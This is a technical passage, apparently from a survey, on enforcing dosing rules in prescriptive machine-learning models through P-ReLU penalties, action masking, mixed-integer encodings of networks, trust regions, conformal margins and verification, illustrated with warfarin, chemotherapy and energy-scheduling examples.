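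Sun and Tsiourvas use this result to turn P-ReLU into a tree. The tree first tests whether the first hidden unit is on, which depends on a weighted sum of the features. Once it is known which earlier units are on, the input to each later unit is also a weighted sum of the features, so the tree can test the hidden units one by one. After all N units have been tested, the K outputs are linear formulas. The tree then finds the lowest output by comparing the outputs in pairs, which takes K(K − 1)/2 further tests. The total depth is N + K(K − 1)/2, which is 2 + 1 = 3 for the two-feature network.

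That depth is an upper limit, and the actual trees can be much smaller. The largest network that Sun and Tsiourvas trained on the warfarin data had 500 hidden units, which allows a depth of 503, but it divided the patients into only about 3,000 regions. A tree with 3,000 leaves is still too large for a person to read. The trees they print come from networks with five hidden units, after they removed units that were always on or always off. The printed tree without a dosing rule has five leaves.

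Adding rules preserves the tree structure. Once the tree has tested whether a rule applies, the penalty is a known constant, either 0 or M, so the outputs are still linear formulas. With C rules, Sun and Tsiourvas give the depth as C + N + K(K − 1)/2, which is 4 for the two-feature example. This formula counts each rule as one question, even if the rule combines several inequalities. If each question can test only one weighted sum, a rule with two inequalities can take two questions, which raises the depth limit for the example to 5. The formula is exact for rules with a single inequality, such as the BMI rule.

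M can also end up inside the tree's questions. One question in the constrained warfarin tree is whether

$$1{,}000\cdot[\text{BMI}>30] - 0.76\cdot[\text{VKORC1 A/A}] \ge -0.16,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. For a patient with a BMI above 30, the left side is at least 999.24, so the answer is always yes and the patient gets Medium. For everyone else who reaches this question, the answer depends on the gene variant.

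### Training records that break the rule

Sun and Tsiourvas show that M never enters the loss if no training record breaks a rule. The sum of the vₜ contains only recorded outcomes and the network's outputs for the treatments it prescribes, and the network does not prescribe a penalized treatment. The squared errors contain only the outputs for treatments that patients received, and these outputs carry no penalty if all of those treatments were permitted.

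One record that breaks the rule is enough to ruin this. Suppose a patient with a BMI of 34 received a Low dose and it was correct, so the outcome is 0. If the network's prediction for Low is 0.3, the squared error should be 0.09. With the penalty included, it is

$$(0 - 1{,}000.3)^2 = 1{,}000{,}600.09,$$

about 11 million times as large. Gradient descent can reduce this error by pushing the network's own prediction for Low towards −1,000. At that point the prediction and the penalty cancel out, the output for Low is close to 0, and the network can prescribe Low to this patient again. Training would therefore undo the rule for the very patients it is meant to cover.

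Sun and Tsiourvas recommend deleting such records before training and call the assumption mild. The warfarin data probably contain some such records, because the simulated doctors had some chance of prescribing Low at every BMI. Deleting them does not bias the predictions for permitted treatments, because whether a record is deleted depends on the patient's features and treatment, not on the outcome. But it wastes information, since the outcomes of patients with a BMI of 31 on a Low dose can help predict those of patients with a BMI of 29, who may still receive that dose.

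Deletion would be unnecessary if the program computed the loss from the outputs before adding the penalty and used the penalised outputs only to pick the treatment. M would then never appear in the loss, whatever the records contain.

With either approach, the rule affects training only through the sum weighted by μ = 0.0001. A network trained with the rule should therefore make almost the same predictions as one trained on the same records without it. If so, a hospital could add a new rule to a trained network, or change an old one, without retraining it.

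### When the rules forbid every treatment

If several rules apply to the same patient, a treatment's total penalty is M times the number of those rules that forbid it. As long as at least one treatment has no penalty, the network picks among the permitted ones. If the rules forbid every treatment, the network still returns the one with the lowest output, which breaks the fewest rules. Sun and Tsiourvas do not discuss this case, and the network's answer does not indicate that the treatment is forbidden.

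Consider three invented rules for warfarin. Patients on an interacting drug must get Low. Patients with a BMI above 30 must get Medium or High. Patients who have had a blood clot while on a Low dose must also get Medium or High. One patient meets all three conditions, and M is 1,000:

| Dose group | Predicted outcome | Rules that forbid it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | BMI, earlier clot | 2,000.2 |
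| Medium | 0.5 | interacting drug | 1,000.5 |
| High | 0.6 | interacting drug | 1,000.6 |

The network prescribes Medium, which breaks the drug rule, because the other two rules outnumber it. The drug rule may be the only one of the three that protects this patient from a serious bleed.

The prescribed dose also depends on how the modeller encoded the rules, even when the patient and the clinical rules are the same. The modeller has to split a condition with an "or" into two rules of this form, one for each alternative. Suppose the drug rule covers two drugs and the patient takes both. Medium and High now carry two penalties each, the same as Low, and the network switches to Low because it has the best predicted outcome.

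When every treatment has the same number of penalties, the network prescribes what it would have prescribed without any rules. This happens, for instance, when a patient meets the conditions of three rules that each forbid a different dose group, because each output then rises by M.

When the rules forbid every treatment for a patient, the conflict does not show up in training. Whatever treatment the patient received was forbidden, so the cleaning step deletes the record.

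A program can detect the conflict before the network prescribes by listing the treatments that every applicable rule permits. If the list is empty, the program should return no dose, refer the patient to a clinician, and name the conflicting rules. Checking the lowest final output also works when M is large enough. With M = 1,000 and predicted outcomes between 0 and 1, a value above 500 means every treatment carries a penalty. The list is safer because it doesn't depend on M or the network's predictions.

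A modeller could also set priorities by giving each rule its own M. If M were 10,000 for the drug rule, the patient in the table would get Low. This makes sense only if clinicians have agreed on the order of priority, and they still need to know that the prescription breaks two rules.

### Masking in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, uses a closely related method called invalid-action masking. Many game-playing programs compute a score for every action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes how programmers replace the scores of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The number is negative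 because higher scores are better here. In the paper's example, four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 0.25. Masking one of them reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 0.33 each.

They also prove that training still works correctly with the mask and that the masked score has zero gradient, so a forbidden action has no direct effect on the weights. Similarly, M does not appear in P-ReLU's loss when the records are clean.

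The mask replaces a forbidden action's score with −100,000,000 instead of adding a penalty for each broken rule, so an action that breaks three rules gets the same score as one that breaks only one. If every action is forbidden, all the scores are equal and the program chooses at random. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter mask, which multiplies each probability by 0 or 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. When every action is forbidden, the rescaling divides by zero. For dosing, this failure is better than a random choice, because an undefined result is easier to notice than a plausible dose.

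Setting M to infinity in P-ReLU would produce undefined outputs for every patient to whom the rule does not apply. The network multiplies M by s, which is zero for these patients, and zero times infinity is undefined in standard computer arithmetic.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with a soft penalty, a negative reward for each invalid action, in a simple strategy game where a program collects resources. With masking, the program earned an average reward of 40 on all four map sizes. With a penalty of 0.01, it also reached 40 on the smallest map, but on the three larger maps no penalty they tried gave an average above 1. With a penalty of 1, the program earned no reward even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged exploration.

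Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for why training without a mask goes badly. Each time the program tries an action where it is invalid, training lowers the action's score. Because the network uses the same weights in every situation, the score also falls in situations the program has not reached yet, including those where the action is valid and necessary. They prove that, under certain conditions, the action's probability in those situations is at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where n is the number of actions and K here is a total that grows with each training step.

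The same thing could happen to a dosing network if a modeller recorded a very bad outcome for every patient who received a forbidden dose. The hidden units are shared, so the prediction for Low might also get worse for patients with a BMI of 28, who are allowed that dose.

One weakness of masks is that the network does not learn the rule. When Huang and Ontañón trained with the mask and then removed it, the average reward on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the program selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues found that a network can do nearly as well without the true mask if it also learns to predict which actions are valid, scoring 43.2 compared with 43.9 with the true mask. With P-ReLU, a hospital that copies the network into another system must therefore copy the rule units too.

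*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies masks that nobody can write down in advance, so the program discovers which actions are invalid by trying them. If validity depends on a weighted sum of d features, and each attempt reveals the exact value of that sum, a program that avoids actions it knows are invalid makes at most d mistakes. In the worst case, no method can do much better. In a hospital, each mistake would mean that a patient received a forbidden dose, which is a strong reason to take the rules from clinicians. Reboul and colleagues also object to putting penalties in the reward, because this mixes the certain fact that an action is not allowed with a noisy measure of how well things went.

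### Constraints in other prescriptive models

Not all later prescriptive networks include hard rules. The network of Bertsimas and colleagues has one output per treatment, like P-ReLU, but uses softmax to turn the outputs into probabilities and prescribes the most probable treatment. They suggest two ways to keep prescriptions realistic: rejecting models that change too many patients' treatments, or adding a penalty to the loss for such changes. These methods limit how often the network departs from what doctors did, but it could still prescribe a forbidden treatment to a particular patient.

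A mask would be easy to add to this network and would avoid P-ReLU's problem with rule-breaking records. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate each patient's outcome under every treatment before training the network. The loss multiplies these estimates by the network's probabilities. A masked treatment has a probability of zero, so it would add neither its estimate nor M to the loss, even if the patient had received that treatment.

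In *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation*, Subramanian, Sun and colleagues (2022) build the tree directly with a MIP. A separate model predicts each person's outcome under every action. The MIP then selects a limited number of paths, each combining feature values with an action, such as "BMI above 30 and no interacting drug: Medium". A constraint on a single path is simple to enforce, because the algorithm discards forbidden paths while it generates candidates. To enforce the BMI rule, it would have to discard both the paths that combine a BMI above 30 with Low and those that prescribe Low without mentioning BMI, since the latter also cover patients with a BMI above 30.

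This approach can also enforce limits that apply to many people at once, which P-ReLU can't do because its penalty depends on one patient's features. For example, a clinic might have enough staff to monitor only 50 patients on High doses. Subramanian and colleagues tested such limits on prices and house upgrades, not on medical data. In a grocery example, a pricing policy without constraints raised estimated revenue by 82.8%. The gain fell to 61.7% when predicted demand had to stay within 50% of its past level, and to 47.5% when the limit was 25%.

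Their MIP also contains a large penalty, but uses it to identify people who have no permitted path. For each person i, a variable sᵢ equals 1 if no selected path covers that person, and the objective adds the penalty whenever sᵢ = 1. If the constraints rule out every path for someone, the solution must set that person's sᵢ to 1. The modeller can then look up the people to whom P-ReLU would silently assign a forbidden treatment, though only those in the training data.

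Constraints that hold for the training data can still fail for new cases. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) addresses this problem for power plants and staff rosters. Its policies decide which plants to switch on before the demand for electricity is known, so nobody can check whether supply will be sufficient. The method therefore requires each constraint to hold with a chosen probability, even if new cases differ somewhat from the training data. When the test data did differ, the method reduced total costs by up to 76.5% compared with a policy trained to copy the best past decisions.

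The BMI rule does not need such a guarantee, because a patient's BMI is known before the network prescribes. A rule about the result of treatment, such as "the INR must stay below 4", would be more like the power plant problem. P-ReLU could apply it only to a predicted INR. Because some predictions would be wrong, adding M would block some safe doses and allow some unsafe ones.

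## Choosing the best permitted dose with the whole network inside an optimisation problem

P-ReLU has one output for each treatment, which works for Low, Medium and High but not for a continuous dose between 0 and 84 mg. In that case, the modeller can make the dose an input instead. The network then takes a patient's features and a dose d and returns one number, such as the predicted harm of that dose for that patient. The prescribed dose is the permitted d with the lowest predicted harm.

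A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver can choose the best permitted dose once the modeller has rewritten the trained network as linear inequalities and added the dosing rules. The network's weights and the patient's features are constants at this stage. The unknowns are the dose and the hidden units' values at that dose.

### Turning a hidden unit into four inequalities

A hidden unit's weighted sum, z, is already linear, so only the step h = max(0, z) needs a 0-1 variable. Let L and U be lower and upper limits on z over all the doses and patients in the problem, with L negative and U positive, and let δ record whether the unit is on. The standard encoding, which Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, use as their baseline, is

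$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le z - L(1-\delta), \qquad h \le U\delta.$$

When δ = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h can't be negative, this case is possible only if z ≥ 0. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ U, which is true anyway.

When δ = 0, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The first then gives z ≤ 0. The third becomes h ≤ z − L, which already holds because z is never below L.

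The sign of z therefore determines which case applies, and h equals max(0, z) in both. At z = 0, δ can take either value, and h is 0 either way. The constants −L and U serve as the big-M values. The modeller can calculate them from the weights and the input ranges, and tight values make the problem much easier to solve. If a unit's z can never be negative, or never positive, the unit needs no 0-1 variable.

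### A dose capped at 35 mg

Take an invented network with two hidden units, already fitted to one patient, that predicts harm as

$$2\max(0,\,40-d) + 3\max(0,\,d-40).$$

The best dose is 40 mg. Each milligram below it adds 2 points of harm and each milligram above it adds 3. With d between 0 and 84, the first unit's weighted sum, 40 − d, runs from −44 to 40, and the second's runs from −40 to 44. The complete problem is to minimise 2h₁ + 3h₂ subject to

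$$h_1 \ge 40-d, \quad h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \le 40-d+44(1-\delta_1), \quad h_1 \le 40\,\delta_1,$$

$$h_2 \ge d-40, \quad h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \le d-40+40(1-\delta_2), \quad h_2 \le 44\,\delta_2.$$

A dosing rule that caps this patient at 35 mg adds one more line, d ≤ 35. There are four combinations of δ₁ and δ₂, few enough to check by hand:

| δ₁, δ₂ | Possible doses | Predicted harm | Best without the rule | Best with d ≤ 35 |
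|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 to 40 mg | 2(40 − d) | 0 at 40 mg | 10 at 35 mg |
| 0, 1 | 40 to 84 mg | 3(d − 40) | 0 at 40 mg | none |
| 1, 1 | 40 mg | 0 | 0 at 40 mg | none |
| 0, 0 | 40 mg | 0 | 0 at 40 mg | none |

The rule moves the optimum from 40 mg to 35 mg and raises predicted harm from 0 to 10. The solver proves that no permitted dose has a predicted harm below 10. In a network with hundreds of units, the solver can't list every combination, so it discards large groups whenever the relaxation shows that they contain no dose better than the best found so far.

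In this example, the first two inequalities for each unit would be enough, because both units add to the harm and minimising it pushes h₁ and h₂ down to the right values. But trained networks also have negative weights. Suppose training had produced a third unit, max(0, d − 60), with a weight of −6. Without the inequalities containing δ, which put an upper limit on the unit's output h₃, the solver could raise h₃ forever and drive predicted harm towards minus infinity.

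### When a solver is worth the trouble

Choosing among a handful of discrete doses doesn't require a solver. A program can run the network once for each dose, discard the forbidden doses and pick the remaining one with the lowest score. This gives the same answer as the MIP, and a colleague can check it in a few minutes. The same method works for a single continuous dose if half-milligram steps are fine enough, because the range from 0 to 84 mg then contains only 169 doses.

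Cutting the network's favourite dose back to the cap is simpler still, and in the example above it also gives 35 mg. With several drugs under a shared limit, it can go wrong. Suppose a patient takes drugs A and B, and predicted harm is 2 points for each milligram of A below 40 plus 1 point for each milligram of B below 30. The ideal doses add up to 70 mg, but a rule limits the total to 60. There are several ways to lose the extra 10 mg:

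| Method | Drug A | Drug B | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both in proportion | 34.3 mg | 25.7 mg | 15.7 |
| Move to the nearest permitted pair | 35 mg | 25 mg | 15 |
| Solve the whole problem | 40 mg | 20 mg | 10 |

The solver takes the whole reduction from drug B, where it does the least harm. A program could still find this pair by trying every combination of two doses. It could not try every combination in the chemotherapy problem from *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021), where a regimen contains up to three of 28 drugs and each drug has an average daily dose and a maximum single dose. There are 3,276 ways to choose three drugs, so even with only ten levels for each of the six dose figures, there are more than three billion possible regimens for every group of patients.

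A solver can also enforce a limit on a predicted effect of the treatment. If a second network predicts toxicity, the modeller can encode it in the same problem, with the same doses as inputs, and require its output to stay below a threshold.

### MIP-DQN: adding the rules after training

The clearest test of this design comes from energy scheduling rather than medicine. In *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023), the task was to set the output of three generators and a battery every hour at the lowest cost, with supply exactly equal to demand. A link to the main grid could absorb up to 30 kW of any difference, which was often not enough.

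Their method, MIP-DQN, trains a value network, which estimates the total future reward of an action in a given situation. Because the actions are continuous, training can't compare them all, so a second network proposes actions to try. The reward includes a soft penalty for any imbalance between supply and demand. After training, Hou and colleagues keep only the value network and encode it as a MIP. Each hour, they fix the current demand, solar output, battery charge and previous generator output, add the balance equation and the limits on how fast generators can change output as constraints, and solve for the action with the highest value.

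The encoding differs slightly from the one above. It splits each unit's weighted sum into a positive and a negative part and uses indicator constraints to force one of them to zero. The value network had three layers of 64 units, so the encoding needed up to 192 binary variables.

Hou and colleagues tested it on 30 days that none of the methods had seen in training. They compared it with three standard reinforcement learning methods that rely on the soft penalty alone, and measured every method's cost against the best schedule that perfect knowledge of the future would allow:

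| Method | Cost above the optimum | Average imbalance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-DQN | 13.7% | 0 | 17 s |
| TD3 | 31.5% | 0.06 MW | 4.9 s |
| DDPG | 47.3% | 0.14 MW | 4.3 s |
| PPO | 52.4% | 0.15 MW | 4.3 s |

The method guarantees this zero imbalance because the balance equation is a hard constraint on the actions. At the end of training, while the second network was still choosing the actions, MIP-DQN had an average imbalance of 12 kW. So the soft penalty brought the imbalance close to zero, and the solver removed what remained.

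The cost figures are harder to interpret because the competing methods differ from MIP-DQN in more than the constraints, and Hou and colleagues attribute part of those methods' extra cost to the imbalances themselves. The figures therefore don't show that hard constraints make schedules cheaper. A fairer test would run the same value network with and without the balance equation.

They also compared MIP-DQN during training with a "safe" version of DDPG, which corrects each proposed action with a learned linear formula. That method performed better at first but never learned to eliminate the imbalance. A linear formula was apparently too crude for the system, and the corrections interfered with learning.

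The rules are applied only at run time, so a hospital could change them without retraining the network, as with P-ReLU. The 17 seconds would hardly matter for a weekly warfarin dose. Hou and colleagues point out that the time depends on the size of the value network, not the energy system.

A follow-up paper, *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues, 2023), extends the method to voltage limits. Voltage results from the chosen action, so the MIP must also include the known physical equations that relate the two. Doctors must instead learn a dose's effect on the INR from data.

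### Chemotherapy with learned limits on toxicity

Maragno and colleagues call this approach constraint learning. They train a model to predict each outcome from the treatment and the patients' characteristics, embed the models in a MIP, and then either optimise a predicted outcome or put a limit on it. Their software accepts ReLU networks, decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models.

In their medical case, Maragno and colleagues design drug regimens for advanced gastric cancer. The data come from 495 clinical trial arms from 1979 to 2012, each a group of patients who received the same regimen. They trained the models on trials up to 2008 and designed regimens for the groups in later trials. For each of these groups, the solver looks for the regimen with the longest predicted survival, subject to limits on several severe side effects and a maximum of three drugs.

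They could not give the regimens to patients. Instead they trained a separate collection of models on all the trials and used it to estimate what would have happened. These are its estimates for the regimens the groups really received, for regimens designed with a limit on every side effect, and for regimens designed with only one limit, on the overall rate of severe side effects:

| | Actual regimens | All limits | Overall limit only |
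|---|---|---|---|
| Within overall limit | 84.7% | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| Within blood toxicity limit | 81.2% | 82.4% | 70.6% |
| Within infection limit | 88.2% | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| Within gastrointestinal limit | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average survival, months | 10.9 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

With only the overall limit, the solver found regimens with longer predicted survival but more blood toxicity and infection than the real regimens. Limiting each side effect separately removed this problem and reduced predicted survival by about 0.4 months. Modellers who want to limit a particular harm should therefore give it its own constraint.

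In the blood toxicity row, only 82.4% of regimens were within the limit according to the evaluation models, even though the solver accepted a regimen only if the embedded model predicted that it would be. The hard constraint applied only to the embedded model's prediction, so it did not guarantee compliance under the evaluation models.

The predictions were also weak on the later trials, where the chosen toxicity models explained between 8% and 20% of the variation between groups and the survival model explained 45%. The gain of 1.2 months is thus an estimate from one set of models of the effect of choices made using another, and it would need a trial to confirm it. None of the embedded models was a neural network, because Maragno and colleagues compared only linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles for these outcomes.

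The table leaves out groups for which no regimen met all the limits. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 85 of the 96 groups in the test set, so about 11 were apparently left out. Maragno and colleagues suggest loosening the limits in such cases, with clinical guidance.

The method has since spread to other cancer treatment. A 2024 paper by Maragno, Buti and others, listed in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), embeds toxicity models in radiotherapy planning.

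### How a solver exploits prediction errors

The main objection to putting a network inside an optimisation problem is that the solver looks for the lowest predicted harm, and a prediction can be low because it is wrong. If 100 regimens all have a true harm of 10 and the network's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 5 on average. The solver picks that regimen, and the true harm to the patient is about twice what the network predicted, even though the network's predictions are right on average across the 100 regimens.

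Errors are often worst where data are scarce. In the 40 mg example, suppose that no patient on record took more than 60 mg, and that the network has the third unit, max(0, d − 60), with its weight of −6. Up to 60 mg, nothing changes. Above it, predicted harm falls by 3 points per milligram, and at 84 mg it is

$$3 \times 44 - 6 \times 24 = -12.$$

Without a dosing rule, the solver now selects 84 mg, more than twice the right dose. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the test patients also took 60 mg or less. A cap at 35 mg would happen to hide the problem, but a rule that set only a minimum dose would not.

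A limit on predicted toxicity has the same problem. More effective doses are often more toxic, so the best regimen tends to have a predicted toxicity exactly at the limit. If the model underestimates toxicity there as often as it overestimates it, the actual toxicity of about half of these regimens is above the limit. The solver also tends to select regimens whose toxicity is underestimated, which raises that share further.

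Hou and colleagues found that MIP-DQN sometimes ran the most expensive generator at peak hours when a cheaper schedule existed. They suspect that errors in the value network gave the worse schedule a higher estimated value. The schedules still satisfied the balance equation. Similarly, prediction errors can lead a solver to choose a poor dose, but that dose will still satisfy any rule written directly as a constraint on it.

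Maragno and colleagues measured the effect in a problem where the true outcomes were known. The task was to design cheap food baskets for the World Food Programme that people would also want to eat, and a formula gave the true palatability of every basket, from 0 to 1. A neural network trained on these data had a mean squared error of 0.001 on ordinary baskets and 0.055 on the baskets the solver chose. The root mean squared error therefore rose from about 0.03 to 0.23, on a scale where the required minimum was 0.5. The other types of model did worse, with mean squared errors of 0.23 to 0.27 on the chosen baskets.

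### Staying near the data

One reply is to forbid the solver from leaving the region where the network has seen data. Maragno and colleagues define this "trust region" as the convex hull of the records, which contains every weighted average of them. If record i has features and doses xᵢ, a candidate x is allowed when

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

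These constraints are linear, so they can be added directly to the MIP. In the food problem, the trust region brought the neural network's error on the chosen baskets back down to 0.001, but roughly doubled the average solving time, from 15 to 28 seconds. In the dose example, the trust region would stop the search at 60 mg and the solver would return to 40 mg.

The hull should cover the patient's features as well as the doses. Suppose frail patients in the records took at most 20 mg and everyone else took up to 84 mg. A hull built from the doses alone would allow 84 mg for a frail patient. If the hull includes frailty as a 0-1 feature, a frail patient's features and dose must be a weighted average of other frail patients' records, so the dose cannot exceed 20 mg. In the chemotherapy study, Maragno and colleagues had to use the treatments alone, because the year of the trial was one of the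 features and all the test trials were later than the training trials.

A trust region is a poor substitute for a written dosing rule. A single frail patient who once took 60 mg would extend the region to 60 mg for all frail patients. The hull can also include empty space between clusters of records, such as a middle dose that nobody took, so Maragno and colleagues build a separate hull around each cluster. They also offer a version that extends a chosen distance beyond the data, since a region that is too tight excludes good treatments merely because they are new.

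Another reply is to ask several models. Maragno and colleagues train P models on random resamples of the data and require most of them to predict a value within the limit τ. This takes another set of big-M constraints. If yᵢ is the prediction of model i, and α is the share of models that may disagree, then

$$y_i \le \tau + M(1 - z_i), \qquad \frac{1}{P}\sum_i z_i \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where zᵢ is a 0-1 variable that can equal 1 only if model i is satisfied. In the food problem, with 25 decision trees, requiring all of them to agree instead of half raised the true palatability by 11.3% and the cost by 2.5%. The drawback is size, because the MIP now contains 25 models. The models also share the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same place.

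### Conformal guarantees

Neither reply says how often the chosen treatment will really respect the limit. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, try to supply that number with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-back data to find out how wide a model's error margin needs to be. Applied to a toxicity limit, it works like this:

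1. Train a model that predicts toxicity from the treatment, and a second model that predicts the size of the first one's error.
2. On records that neither model has seen, divide each actual error by its predicted size.
3. Sort these ratios and take one near the top as the safety factor q. With 200 records and a target of 90%, it is the 181st smallest.
4. In the MIP, replace "predicted toxicity ≤ limit" with "predicted toxicity + q × predicted error ≤ limit".

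If the predicted toxicity is 0.20, the predicted error is 0.04 and q is 1.5, the solver treats the toxicity as 0.26. A limit of 0.25 therefore excludes a regimen that the plain constraint would have accepted. The margin grows with the error predicted by the second model, so regimens in uncertain regions are less likely to meet the limit. The MIP contains only two models, however many records there are.

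Ovalle and colleagues tested this on the design of a chemical reactor, using 100 optimisation problems and four types of model. With a target of 90%, their method's solutions met the true requirement at least 90% of the time for every model type. A single model without a margin missed the target for every type, and among ensembles of up to 50 models, only those made of neural networks came close. The margin made the solutions about 7% worse on average than those of the other neural network methods, but the solver ran about a hundred times faster than with ensembles. On a version of the food basket problem, only their method reached 90%, and the objective differed by only about 1%. Their method also reached a target of 95% in both problems.

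The theoretical guarantee is less solid than these results. It assumes that whether a treatment passes the stricter constraint is unrelated to whether its error margin contains the true value, both among treatments that respect the limit and among those that exceed it. Ovalle and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but admit that it could fail. It must fail for treatments that exceed the limit, because if one of them passes, its whole margin lies below the limit and therefore misses the true value, which lies above.

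The calibration supports only the weaker claim that, if treatments exceeding the limit are drawn at random, at most about 10% of them will pass. If 900 of 1,000 candidate regimens are too toxic, up to about 90 of them could pass, alongside at most 100 safe ones. The solver doesn't choose among these at random, so the calibration doesn't limit the chance that its choice is too toxic. The reason to trust the method is that it worked on two test problems, neither of them medical.

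The reactor data came from randomly sampled settings, whereas doctors choose doses deliberately, which can bias a model trained on hospital records. A conformal margin covers only errors in predicting what happened to patients like those on record, so it does not correct this bias.

Even a sound 90% guarantee would be too weak for a rule that a clinician regards as absolute. Where possible, such a rule should be a cap on the dose in milligrams, which needs no prediction. The conformal margin is better suited to limits that can't be written as a dose, such as a maximum rate of infection. If the toxicity model is poor, the margin may become so wide that no treatment satisfies the limit.

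### Larger networks

Each hidden unit that can switch on and off adds a 0-1 variable, so the optimisation problem grows with the network. Zeng and colleagues used a task in which the solver adjusts the chemistry of 500 water samples to make as many as possible drinkable. Encoding their largest network expanded the problem from 500 variables to 5.9 million, with 7.8 million constraints, and the solver had not finished after two hours. Much of this growth comes from copying the network for every sample. A dosing program that treats one patient at a time would need only one copy, or about 12,000 variables by the same count.

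Their alternative keeps the network out of the MIP. It makes two copies of the decision, which for dosing would be the dose. A MIP solver chooses the first copy so that it obeys the rules, and gradient descent adjusts the second to improve the network's prediction. The program alternates between these two steps, with a penalty on the difference between the copies, until they agree. On a medium-sized network with 500 samples, this took 8.7 seconds, compared with at least 900 for the big-M encoding, and the solutions were about equally good. The method also works with types of network that have no convenient big-M encoding, such as the recurrent networks often used for data that change over time.

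This approach doesn't guarantee finding the optimum. The proof that the two copies converge assumes that the network's contribution to the objective is convex, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum, and most trained networks don't satisfy this. In practice, all runs with the three largest networks converged within 50 rounds, but only 40% of runs with the smallest network and half of those with a recurrent network did.

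If the program stops before the two copies of the dose agree, the first copy still obeys a cap in milligrams, because the MIP solver enforces the rules on it in every round. That copy may exceed a limit on predicted toxicity, though, because the limit applies only to the second copy. A hospital would therefore have to run the network once more on the final dose, to check its predicted toxicity, before anyone prescribed it.

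## Proving or repairing rule compliance in the network's weights

P-ReLU's rule units and the run-time solver both enforce a dosing rule at the moment of prescribing. A plain network has neither, so its weights alone determine whether it follows the rule. A solver can use big-M constraints to prove that a trained network never breaks the rule, to change the weights if it does, or to choose all the weights subject to the rule from the start.

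### Searching for a patient who breaks the rule

Developers usually test a network on held-out records, which can miss a broken rule completely. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen radiotherapy requests and send impossible ones to a physicist. In some networks' training data, every request that the jaw dose made impossible was also impossible for another reason. A network trained on such data can ignore the jaw dose and still pass every test that uses the same kind of requests.

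Verification searches over all possible patients instead of checking a set of test patients. The modeller encodes the trained network with the same inequalities as before and keeps its weights fixed, but the patient's features are now variables with stated ranges. Two further constraints require that the rule's condition holds and that the network's dose breaks the rule. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they describe a counterexample, meaning a patient for whom the network breaks the rule. If it proves the problem infeasible, no such patient exists within the ranges.

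Take an invented network with one hidden unit. It sets the weekly warfarin dose from weight w in kilograms and age a in years:

$$d = 15 + \max(0,\; 0.4w - 0.5a + 20).$$

The rule is that patients aged 80 or over get at most 30 mg. The search covers ages from 80 to 90 and weights from 50 to 100 kg, so the unit's weighted sum z lies between −5 and 20. The solver looks for values of w, a, h and δ that satisfy

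$$h \ge z, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le z + 5(1-\delta), \quad h \le 20\,\delta, \quad 15 + h \ge 30.1.$$

The last inequality requires the dose to exceed the limit by at least 0.1 mg. If δ = 0, the dose is 15 mg, so there is no violation. If δ = 1, a violation requires z to be at least 15.1. An 80-year-old who weighs 100 kg has z = 20 and gets 35 mg, so this patient is a counterexample, as is almost any 80-year-old above 87.5 kg. An 80-year-old who weighs 70 kg gets only 23 mg. A test set with few heavy patients of that age could easily contain no violations.

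Suppose the constant in the network is 15 instead of 20. Then z is at most 15, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ 15δ, and no patient's dose can reach 30.1 mg. The solver returns "infeasible", which proves that the network follows the rule, up to the margin, for everyone in the ranges. The proof does not cover patients outside the ranges, such as an 80-year-old who weighs 105 kg and would get 32 mg.

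*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) stresses that the M values must be valid bounds on z. If the modeller had used M = 10 instead of 20 for the original network, h ≤ 10δ would have excluded every counterexample, and the solver would have wrongly certified the network as safe. Rounding errors can also produce false proofs.

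The modeller can also drop the violation constraint and maximise the dose to find the network's largest possible violation. Here the maximum is 35 mg, which is 5 mg over the cap. For a network that chooses among dose groups, a violation occurs when a forbidden group has the lowest output. If Low is forbidden, encoding this requires two inequalities, one comparing Low's output with Medium's and the other comparing it with High's.

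Proofs become slow for large networks. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe faster tools that give up completeness. They compute a range that contains every possible output. If the whole range obeys the rule, the network is proven to comply. If it doesn't, the network may still comply, because the range can be wider than the real outputs.

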